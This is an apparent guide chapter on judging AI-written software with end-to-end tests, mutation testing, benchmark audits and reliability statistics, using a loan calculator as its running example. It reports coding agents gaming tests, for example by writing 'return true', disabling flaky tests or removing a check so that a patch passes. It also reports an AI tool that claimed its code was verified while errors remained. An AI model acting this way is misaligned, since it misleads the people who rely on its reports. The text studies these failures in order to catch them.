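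Some testers compare a screenshot of the page with a stored image. This catches faults that a check on the text would miss, such as a payment shown in white text on a white background. But a new font, a wider window or a different browser can change thousands of pixels without affecting any customer. One test in the study by Romano and colleagues used a picture from an outside server and failed whenever it loaded too slowly. The stored image also usually comes from the agent's own page, so it is not evidence that the first version looked right.

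### Retrying until green

If each of 100 tests fails at random 1% of the time, a correct program will pass all of them in only 37% of runs. Many teams therefore rerun failed tests and count a test as passed if any attempt succeeds. Luo and colleagues report that Google's system reran a failing test ten times and labelled it flaky if it passed at least once.

The trouble is that some faults in the program also occur only some of the time. Suppose the loan page fails to save a quote in a share q of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tool that allows k attempts will report a pass with probability 1 − qᵏ:

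| How often saving fails | One attempt | Three attempts | Eleven attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% pass | 99.2% pass | almost always passes |
| 50% | 50% pass | 87.5% pass | 99.95% pass |
| 90% | 10% pass | 27.1% pass | 68.6% pass |

A page that loses one in five customers' quotes will nearly always pass a test that allows three attempts. If the test allows eleven, even a page that loses nine in ten quotes will pass more often than not.

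Such faults are common enough to worry about. In 38 of the 161 cases that Luo and colleagues classified, developers changed the program as well as the test, and nearly all of those changes fixed a bug. The sample includes only flaky tests that somebody repaired, so the share with such faults among all flaky tests could be quite different.

Developers often don't repair flaky tests. In 73 of the cases that Romano and colleagues studied, developers removed the test, disabled it or arranged for its failures not to count. A coding agent with permission to edit the tests can do the same. The lender should keep the result of every attempt, including the ones before the final pass. If a test passes on the second try, someone can run it another fifty times and look at the failures. If the server shows that a save failed, the program has a fault, however often the test passes afterwards.

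### Letting a model operate the browser

Researchers also use end-to-end tests to grade coding agents. One benchmark, SWE-Lancer (2025), consists of freelance programming jobs worth a million dollars in total. The jobs are limited changes to existing software, so testers can write scripts for pages they have seen.

That is harder when every agent builds its own application from scratch, because each agent arranges and labels its pages differently. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) got around this by writing the test steps in plain English and having a language model carry them out in a browser. A step might be "Create an account with the email X", and the model works out where to click.

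Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* has 100 short requests for web applications, such as a habit tracker or a tool for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the requests and tests, and two product managers edited them and checked that each request included everything its tests required. According to the benchmark's web page, software engineers also triple-checked each test. The coding agent gets up to five hours to build an application. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then operates the browser in a fresh session for each test and marks each step as a pass or a fail.

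In the original paper, from March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 61.8% on the 50 applications used for scoring. By 7 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 92.39%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 91.91% and Claude Haiku 5.5 with 90.44%. The half-point difference between the first two means little, since the leading models' scores in March had standard errors of four to five points. The errors were that large because an agent can do very well on one application and very badly on the next.

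The scoring rule also lets a typical test pass with one failed step, because a test needs only 90% of its steps to succeed and the average test has about ten. Written in plain English, the script for the loan page could also have ten steps: open the page, fill in three boxes, press "Calculate", check the payment, press "Save quote", check the message, reload the page and check that the quote is still there. It would pass under the 90% rule even if the quote vanished after the reload. That may be fine for comparing models, but the lender should require every important step to succeed.

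To find out whether a model can judge these tests, Tran and colleagues had people repeat 1,401 steps by hand on 18 applications. Two reviewers judged each application without seeing each other's marks. This is how often the reviewers agreed with each model, and with each other:

| Who judged the steps | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
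| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |
| Another human reviewer | 88.6% to 93.6% |

Three of the models came close to human agreement. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, which would give about 50% agreement, so its errors must have been systematic. It was also one of the best models at building the applications, with a score of 53.5%, so being good at writing software evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of it.

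Even at 86.4% agreement, the model and people disagree on about one step in seven. The figure also doesn't distinguish false passes from false alarms. If 85% of the steps worked, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 85% of the time and never find a fault. The lender would want to know what share of the failures found by people the model also caught.

The applications in that comparison came from models that scored around 50% or less on the benchmark. The best models now score over 90%, so there are fewer real failures, and the judge's mistakes may account for a larger share of the failures it reports. When Tran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same applications five times, its scores were fairly stable, but a judge can repeat the same mistake each time.

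Models that used the browser more while building an application tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 between browser use and accuracy. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application, and the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 37.9%, made 9.4. Checking its own pages probably helps an agent, though better models may simply do more of everything. An agent's own checks don't replace a test by someone else. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes an application for which Google's tool reported at every iteration that its code was verified, while the tester kept finding errors.

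### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

A much larger project shows what browser tests can miss when they all use the software in the same way. Next.js is a framework, ready-made code for building websites. In February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare released vinext, which reimplements most of Next.js's functions. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that he directed an AI model that wrote almost every line, at a cost of about $1,100.

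Faulkner would describe a task, let the AI write the code and its tests, and merge the result if the tests passed. If they failed, the AI got the error messages and tried again. By the time of the announcement, the project had over 1,700 tests of individual parts and 380 Playwright tests.

Some of those tests were fully external. They came from the Next.js project, which has thousands of end-to-end tests, and from a conformance suite for running Next.js sites on Cloudflare. The AI wrote others along with the code, and Faulkner doesn't say how many of each there were. He also used a separate browser tool to look at the finished pages, and says it caught subtle problems that the tests of individual parts had missed. He regularly had to correct the AI when it confidently wrote something that didn't match what Next.js does.

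He described vinext as experimental and warned that nobody had tried it with heavy traffic, although one customer was already using it for a government website. Within days, outsiders found serious faults. Hacktron, a security company, ran its own AI tool on the code and got 45 findings, of which a person confirmed 24 (*vinext*, 2026).

The worst fault, in Hacktron's view, was that one visitor's request could pick up another visitor's login. The program kept information about the current request in a place that all requests shared, so a request that started before the previous one finished could overwrite its data. Hacktron says the tests sent only one request at a time, which would not trigger the fault.

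On the loan page, a fault like this might show one customer another customer's saved quotes. The Playwright script above would not detect it, however often it ran, because it uses a single browser session. A better test opens two sessions, signs in as two customers and has both load their quotes at the same time, many times. Hacktron demonstrated the fault in vinext by sending 20 requests for each of two users at once and then searching the replies for the wrong name.

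Another fault involved stored copies of replies, which let a site answer faster. Next.js avoids sharing a stored reply when the request contains login details, but vinext gave the first user's reply to everyone. Hacktron says Next.js's rule was in neither its documentation nor its tests. Someone could still have found the difference by running the two frameworks side by side with two users, because Next.js itself follows the rule.

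Vercel, the company behind Next.js, independently found some of the same problems. Its chief executive, posting as @rauchg, counted seven problems, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass in Cloudflare's AI-generated Next.js* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) reports another critical fault. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and the other two who reported problems sell tools for checking code, so all three had something to gain from the attention. Hacktron says Cloudflare fixed the problems Hacktron reported.

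### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM's three-person AI team, which forbids people to write or review code, relies on end-to-end tests even more heavily. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how the team checks the results instead. McCarthy is StrongDM's chief technology officer, so this is the company's own account.

The team began with ordinary tests in the codebase. The agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing any work. The team then switched to "scenarios", which are stories about what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase. A scenario for the loan page might be "A customer gets a quote for 200,000 over thirty years, saves it, and finds it again the next day on another computer."

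A language model judges whether each run through a scenario would probably satisfy the user. StrongDM then calculates a figure it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

McCarthy gives two reasons for using a share instead of a pass or fail: much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, so it can behave differently each time, and judging the result often takes a language model. A share also records intermittent failures, which retrying a test until it passes would hide. If saving a quote fails in a fifth of the runs, satisfaction for that scenario is 80%, but a tool that allows three attempts would nearly always report a pass.

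An overall average can still hide a serious fault. If the lender runs each of 200 scenarios ten times, one scenario that fails every time lowers satisfaction only from 100% to 99.5%. That scenario could be the one about finding a saved quote the next day. The lender should check the figure for each scenario and decide in advance which scenarios must never fail. McCarthy's post doesn't give any satisfaction scores or the minimum score StrongDM requires for a release.

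### Copies of outside services

StrongDM's software manages who has access to other companies' services, such as Okta for logins and Slack for office messages. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes risky, because they limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy test traffic as abuse. Testers also can't make them fail on demand.

The team therefore had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy says the copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour. A screenshot in Willison's post shows simulated employees introducing themselves in the copy of Slack. These employees will soon need access to other systems.

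As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responds the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, added that the agents had to make them work with the most popular client libraries, which programmers use to connect their code to the real service. Those libraries already work with the original, so they are a useful external test of the copy.

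StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says the team then compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. Like any differential comparison, this covers only the requests that somebody tried. A copy can also go out of date. If Okta changes how it reports a blocked account, the copy will keep giving the old answer and the scenarios will keep passing. Running a few tests against the real service every day would help catch that.

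Results from Vibe Code Bench suggest that outside services are a hard part of building an application. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.25% on applications that used neither email nor payments and 29.58% on those that used both. Only seven of the 50 applications used both, and those seven may have been harder in other ways.

StrongDM's method is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison thought the approach would be far less interesting at that price, though he hoped others could use the same ideas for much less.

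### Agents that build, test and judge

The main objection to this arrangement is that one model writes the software and a similar one judges it, so both may overlook the same fault. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that human testers are useful because they make different assumptions from the person who wrote the code. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent doesn't prevent shared mistakes, because the judge can misunderstand a scenario the same way the agent misunderstood the request.

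This can also happen with the copies of outside services. If the agent that built the copy of Okta and the agent that wrote the product both misread Okta's documentation in the same way, the product will work with the copy and fail with the real Okta. This is a realistic worry, given the shared mistakes in separately written AI programs described in the previous section.

The Stanford post overstates its case when it says that no human wrote the tests. According to the same post, people curate the scenarios, and StrongDM says on its website that people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. The comparison with the live services also adds evidence that doesn't come from a model. Neither point fully answers the objection about the judge, because a model can still misjudge a run even when a person has written an excellent scenario.

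The study by Tran and colleagues offers a way to test that. Their reviewers' marks showed that GPT-5.2 was a poor judge, which agreement between AI systems could not have shown. McCarthy's post doesn't report a similar check at StrongDM. The lender could have two employees grade a hundred runs, including some with known faults, without seeing the model's verdicts.

It can also keep the model from judging questions that a script can answer. A monthly payment of 1,204.66 looks reasonable for a loan of 200,000 with a 1% fee, and a model judging whether the customer would be satisfied may well accept it. A script that compares it with the accounts department's figure of 1,211.09 will reject it. The model is more useful for judging whether a customer would understand the error message for a negative number of months, which can't be checked against a fixed value.

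## Measuring whether a test suite would notice a fault

The lender can check a model judge by giving it runs with known faults, and can check a test suite in a similar way, by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Counting the tests is easier, but it is a poor measure of whether the suite would notice a fault. Bun's suite made over a million comparisons and still missed at least 19 regressions.

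### Line coverage

Many testing tools report line coverage, which is the share of the program's lines that ran during the tests. Suppose the arithmetic in the agent's calculator, without the arrangement fee, looks like this:

```
def monthly_payment(amount, annual_rate, months):
    if months < 1 or months > 360:
        raise ValueError("Enter a term from 1 to 360 months")
    r = annual_rate / 100 / 12
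    if r == 0:
        return round(amount / months, 2)
    return round(amount * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -months), 2)
```

In Python, `raise` stops with an error, `**` means "to the power of" and `round(..., 2)` rounds to two decimal places. The tests on the four loans in the lender's first test file run every line, so line coverage is 100%. The loan with a term of −360 months triggers the error, the interest-free loan uses the special case, and the other two use the formula.

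Coverage would also be 100% if the script ran the same four loans and never checked the results. It records that a line ran, whether or not any test depended on what the line did. A high figure is therefore very little evidence that the tests would notice a fault, but a low one is useful because tests can't find a fault in a line that never runs.

Real tests often check too little in this way. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg, an early program that repaired bugs by trying small changes until all the tests passed. Some of those tests checked only the exit code, a number that normally shows whether a program finished without an error. A loan calculator that printed nothing could pass such a test.

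Newer tests have similar gaps. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 large changes to open-source software for training and running AI models. Fifteen were meant to save time, memory or network traffic, but for 13 of those the developers' tests never checked the saving. One change was supposed to send only the values that had changed since the last step. A version that sent 65,536 values when only 655 had changed still passed the tests.

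### Mutation testing

Mutation testing asks whether the tests would fail if the program were slightly wrong:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program and make sure they all pass.
2. Make a copy of the program with one small change, such as `<` instead of `<=`. Testers call this copy a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one fails, the tests have caught it.
4. Repeat this with many other changes, one at a time.
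5. Look at the mutants that no test caught.

Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them. The score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants made − mutants that change no behaviour)

Here are five mutants of the loan function, with the results from the lender's four tests:

| Change | Effect | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `1 - (1 + r)` becomes `1 + (1 + r)` | The standard loan costs 857.60 a month | yes |
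| `months > 360` becomes `months >= 360` | The calculator refuses thirty-year loans | yes |
| `months > 360` becomes `months > 361` | The calculator accepts a term of 361 months | no |
| `amount / months` becomes `amount / 360` | Every interest-free loan runs for 360 months | no |
| `months < 1` becomes `months <= 0` | None, since months are whole numbers | impossible |

The score is 2 / (5 − 1), or 50%, even though line coverage is 100%. One test runs the line changed in the fourth mutant and checks the answer, but its loan lasts 360 months, so the answer is 555.56 with or without the change.

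Two more tests catch the remaining mutants. One requires an error for 361 months, and the other expects 1,111.11 a month for an interest-free loan of 200,000 over 180 months. The score is then 100%, but only for these five mutants. All the loans with interest still have a 6% rate, so a calculator that rounds the monthly rate to four decimals would pass the tests.

### Running it without reading the code

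The lender doesn't have to read the code for any of this, because ready-made tools, such as Stryker for JavaScript, make the changes and run the tests. To keep its tests hidden from the coding agent, the lender can have a contractor or a second agent run the tool in a separate environment.

The tool reports the uncaught mutants as changes to lines of code, which most lenders won't understand, so whoever runs it should translate each one into an example. For the fourth mutant, the example might be "For an interest-free loan of 200,000 over 180 months, one version shows 1,111.11 and the other shows 555.56. Which is right?" The accounts department can answer that, and its answer becomes a new test. If the original version is wrong, the lender has found a real fault.

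If nobody can find an input on which the two versions differ, the mutant may be harmless, or the person or agent looking may have missed such an input. No method can settle this for every program. A cautious lender can count the doubtful mutants as uncaught, which makes the score a little too low.

The lender can also do a crude check in a few minutes. It asks someone other than the coding agent to make a copy of the calculator that adds 1.00 to every payment. It opens the page, checks that it shows 1,200.10 for the standard loan, and runs the tests. If they all pass, something is badly wrong. Perhaps the tests never ran, or they ran on a different copy.

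Mutation testing takes a lot of computing because the tests have to run again for every mutant. With a thousand mutants, a ten-second suite needs nearly three hours, and a five-minute browser suite needs about 83 hours. It makes sense to run the quick tests against many mutants and the browser tests against a few hand-picked faults.

A high score doesn't mean the expected values are right. If the agent misread the fee and wrote a test expecting 1,204.66, that test will still catch most changes to the arithmetic. Mutation testing also can't reveal a feature the agent forgot, because the missing feature has no code to change. The lender can cover these cases with faults based on the request instead of the code. For each sentence in the request, someone makes a version of the program that violates it, such as one with no fee or one that spreads the fee over the months. Egashira and colleagues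 made their faulty copies this way to grade tests written by AI models.

### Before the change, and with nothing inside

A check that takes much less work is to run each new test on the program as it was before the change. A test of the new fee should expect 1,211.09, and the old calculator shows 1,199.10, so the test should fail. If it passes, it isn't testing the fee. For example, a test that only requires a payment of at least 1,199 would pass on both versions. The check doesn't apply to tests of things that already worked, which should pass before and after the change.

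A test that fails on the old version can still miss faults in the new one. Suppose the new page should show the fee next to the words "Arrangement fee", and the test only looks for those words. The test fails on the old page, which doesn't have them, and passes on any page that does, even if the fee shown is wrong.

A hollow version of the program exposes this weakness. It has the right boxes, buttons and function names, but nothing behind them works. Deng and colleagues made one for each task by taking the developers' finished code and making every newly added function stop with an error. They kept a new test only if it passed on the finished code three times in a row and failed on the old code, the hollow version and several deliberately wrong versions.

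For a test of the lender's fee, the same requirements would be:

| Version of the calculator | The test should |
|---|---|
| Before the fee | fail |
| Right labels, no calculation | fail |
| Fee spread over 360 months | fail |
| Correct | pass every time |

When an agent builds a whole program from scratch, there is no earlier version, so the hollow version matters more. It also shows a weakness in the lender's first test file. The test with −360 months passes if the calculator shows an error and no payment, so a calculator that only shows errors will pass it. The tester can fix this by entering a valid loan in the same test and requiring a payment for it.

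Deng and colleagues used an AI agent to write both the wrong versions and the new tests. Six AI models then made 216 attempts at the 36 tasks. The developers' tests accepted 102 of these attempts, and the new tests rejected 33 of those, or 32%. Many of the newly caught faults involved data that a program keeps between actions. The developers' tests missed them because they mostly checked the result of a single call. The loan page would have a fault like this if it calculated the first loan correctly and then used the first loan's fee for the second.

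### The flush case

A test can fail on the old code, pass on the correct code and still pass on a wrong repair. That happened with Django's flush command, described earlier. The project's own test passed on both Devstral's correct fix and Qwen's patch, which flushes after every write but leaves the flush command broken.

Gao traced where the flushes in that test came from:

| Step | Qwen's repair | Devstral's repair and the official one |
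|---|---|---|
| Write some text | flush | nothing |
| Give the flush command | nothing | flush |
| Write more text | flush | nothing |
| Python discards the output object | nothing | flush |
| Was there a flush at any point? | yes | yes |

The test checks only the last row, so it can't tell a flush caused by the command from one caused by a write.

Gao had predicted only one flush from the correct repairs and did not expect the one in the fourth row. It seems to come from Python's cleanup, which flushes and closes an output object that the program no longer needs. The correct repairs therefore pass even if someone deletes the flush command from the test, although the test is meant to check that command.

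A test that clears the record just before the command, as Gao's own test does, won't count flushes from earlier writes. If it also requires a new flush before the command finishes, it won't count flushes from later writes or cleanup.

Ordinary mutation testing might not have revealed the problem. The obvious mutant of the official repair deletes the flushing line. This restores the old behaviour, which the test already rejects, so the mutant counts as caught. Qwen's repair does flush, but at the wrong time, and small changes to correct code seldom produce that kind of fault.

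The browser test in the previous section has the same weakness. It presses "Calculate", then "Save quote", reloads the page and expects one saved quote. Suppose the agent's page saves a quote whenever someone presses "Calculate", and the "Save quote" button only shows a message. The page would pass the test, but customers would find quotes in their list that they never chose to save. To catch this, the script should check that the list is still empty just before it presses "Save quote".

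### How often tests accept faulty code

Researchers can measure false passes by taking programs that passed a set of tests and checking them more thoroughly. Qi and colleagues did this for the repair tool GenProg, which earlier papers had credited with fixing 55 of 105 defects. They found that it had correctly fixed only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs.

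Of the 110 GenProg patches that did produce the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting some functionality, which often removed the failing behaviour along with something users wanted. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which could only delete functionality, and it found correct repairs for three defects. When they gave GenProg better tests, it stopped producing patches for the defects it had repaired incorrectly.

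In the 2023 EvalPlus project, Liu, Xia and colleagues examined whether the public tests in a popular benchmark were thorough enough to find faults in AI-written code.

Many later measurements use SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report or request and the old code, then writes a patch. The task counts as solved if the patch passes the tests from the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that professional programmers screened.

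In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three AI systems that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for that fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. A principal can avoid this kind of false pass by running the old tests as well as the new ones.

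Their own tool, PatchDiff, asks a language model to write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the AI's patch, or the other way round. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always a fault, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, depending on how many of those 51 are wrong.

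One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points with the message that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also points with imaginary coordinates. Similarly, if a customer complains that the lender's calculator refuses a term of 360 months, a coding agent could resolve the complaint by removing the limit altogether.

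Wang and colleagues also tried two tools that generate tests to increase coverage. Neither found a difference on any of 133 patches, while PatchDiff found one on 56 of them. But one tool produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for only 40, so this is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench, at about $1.60 per task, and checked the resulting disagreements by hand. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Within those tasks, the extra tests rejected 15.7% of the patches that had passed in SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% in SWE-bench Lite, a separate selection of 300 tasks. These shares cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, so the rates for the whole benchmark are lower.

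In one task, a function for fitting curves had to cope with missing data. The developers' test left out values in both columns. An AI's patch handled that but stopped with an error when only one column had a gap.

Some of the false passes that Yu and colleagues found came from the program the benchmark used to read results from the test logs, not from the tests themselves. The program misread results that took up two lines. Correcting it exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

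### What 20,375 accepted programs contained

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* also includes a much larger audit, of AtCoder, a programming-contest site with its own hidden tests. The audit covered 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted as solutions to 106 problems. Coding agents wrote new tests for each problem. They saw the problem and one correct solution, but not the programs being audited or AtCoder's tests.

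OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%. Together, five agents found 906, or 4.4%. Codex missed 317 of them, which is a good reason to use more than one agent, although combining models' tests helped only a little in the study by Egashira and colleagues. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* treats 906 as a minimum because all five agents may have missed other faulty programs.

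The researchers used the answer on which eight accepted solutions agreed as the expected output. They also checked that each input followed the problem's rules, because a program may do anything with an input that the problem rules out. Codex's tests gave 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 after comparing them with the answers of more accepted programs, nearly all of them in a single problem where the eight solutions had been misleading, and another 15 because the outputs differed only by a tiny rounding error. Without these last two checks, nearly a fifth of the reported faults would have been false alarms.

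AtCoder's tests were still slightly better than any one agent's at catching faults in programs the site had rejected. They caught 93.6%, and the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%.

The measurements give very different rates of false passes:

| Source | Accepted programs examined | Found or estimated to be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, one agent | 20,375 contest programs by people | 2.9% |
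| *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, five agents | the same programs | 4.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, all old tests | 877 AI patches | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate | the same patches | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 584 AI patches, weak tests only | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 599 AI patches, weak tests only | 28.4% |
| Deng and colleagues | 102 large AI-written changes | 32% |

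Much of this variation comes from the tasks. Contest problems are short and exact, and the contest sites write tests to catch wrong answers. The changes in InfraDev average 1,818 lines, and developers wrote their tests with a particular solution already in hand. A lender's ordinary web application is probably somewhere in between, but none of these figures is an estimate for the lender's own calculator, whose tests could be better or much worse.

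### How often tests reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified also has the opposite problem. When OpenAI created it in 2024, the reviewers looked mainly for tests that were too strict and descriptions that were too vague, but they missed quite a few. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

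In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the description. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the bug report, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

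OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from the 500 because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct code makes a model fail, so these tasks will contain more bad tests than a random sample of the same size would.

Suppose 4 of the lender's 100 tests are wrong, and the agent's first calculator fails those 4 and 20 others. Wrong tests then account for 4 of the 24 failures. Once the agent fixes all the real faults, the wrong tests account for every remaining failure, although the suite is still 96% right. OpenAI's 59.4% likewise applies only to the 138 tasks it audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500, and nobody audited the other 362 in this way.

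A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter, memorized from Django's release notes, that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

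OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

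This selection was also not random, but these percentages are of all 731 tasks, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks couldn't be solved from the information given. The audit's definition of broken is narrower, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so they can accept incorrect code. The human engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the whole set, and the agents did so in 4.1%. This may help explain how the best models could score 80.3% when only about 70% of the tasks are sound, since a score that high requires passing some of the broken ones.

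Deng and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions for 19 tasks with the developers' original descriptions. GPT-6 Sol's solve rate fell from 52.6% to zero, largely because the descriptions left out names that the tests needed.

The lender can look for false alarms by doing the reverse of mutation testing. It asks someone to change details that the request leaves open, such as the order of the boxes, the colour of the button or the wording of an error message. Every test should still pass. If one fails, the lender can correct the test or, if it cares about the detail that changed, add that detail to the request.

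## How much confidence a clean run supports

Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion pairs a second, it would now take about seven months. But many programs work with 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2¹²⁸ pairs of those at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

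Dijkstra pointed out that the circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. It still had to be able to do all of them correctly, because nobody knew in advance which ones people would need.

If the possible inputs are few enough, testing can show that there are no bugs, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. If the lender offered only loans of 200,000 at 6%, 360 tests would cover all 360 possible terms. But if it accepted any amount up to 1,000,000 in steps of a cent, and any rate up to 20% in steps of 0.001%, there would be about 720 trillion possible loans, and testing a thousand a second would take about 23,000 years.

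Dijkstra concluded that anyone who wants to be sure of a program has to look at how it works inside. A lender that doesn't read the code can't do that, but it can use tests to estimate how often the calculator goes wrong.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose the calculator shows the wrong payment for a share p of the loans that customers enter. The lender tests n loans picked at random from the same kinds of loans. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean run, in which every test passes, is:

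P(all n pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, a run of 1,000 tests is clean 37% of the time, and a run of 3,000 only about 5% of the time. So if 3,000 tests all pass, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. Statisticians say that the run excludes higher rates at 95% confidence. For any n, the rates it excludes are those for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the run excludes failure rates above about 3/n.

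| Random tests, all passed | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 200,000 | above 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | above 1 in a billion |

The third row is the size of each overnight run in which Regehr found no further miscompiled programs. If the lender's calculator passes that many tests and customers ask for 50,000 quotes a year, the bound allows up to 0.75 wrong quotes a year on average.

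A lender that demands a clean run will also reject many calculators that are good enough. Suppose it can tolerate a failure rate of 0.1% and a calculator's true rate is half that. A run of 3,000 tests will be clean only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore plans the number of tests to account for both kinds of mistake, accepting a bad calculator and rejecting a good one. The lender could, for example, run 20,000 tests and allow up to 12 failures. A calculator with a failure rate of 0.05% would then pass 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% only 4% of the time.

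### One failure in a billion

Some software has to be far more reliable than a loan calculator. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They don't think this is too strict, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years.

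*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Testing can't show that a system meets this requirement, because a tester would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see one failure at that rate. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

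Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion in another way. Suppose someone starts with no idea how reliable a program is and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, unless there were already strong reasons to trust the program.

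Fixing faults as they appear doesn't get around this, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that its developers kept testing and repairing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

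The loan calculator is an easier case. Butler and Finelli note that very high reliability can be measured if a system receives few inputs in use and a tester can run inputs much faster than they arrive in use. By calling the calculating code directly, the lender could test 10,000 loans a second and get through 3 billion in three and a half days. Testing them through a browser, at five seconds a loan, would take about 475 years.

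With that many tests, the main worry is whether the reference system is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the oracle and the test equipment can be trusted. If the branch calculator is wrong on one loan in a million and the new calculator copies the mistake, all 3 billion comparisons will pass even though the true failure rate is a thousand times the bound.

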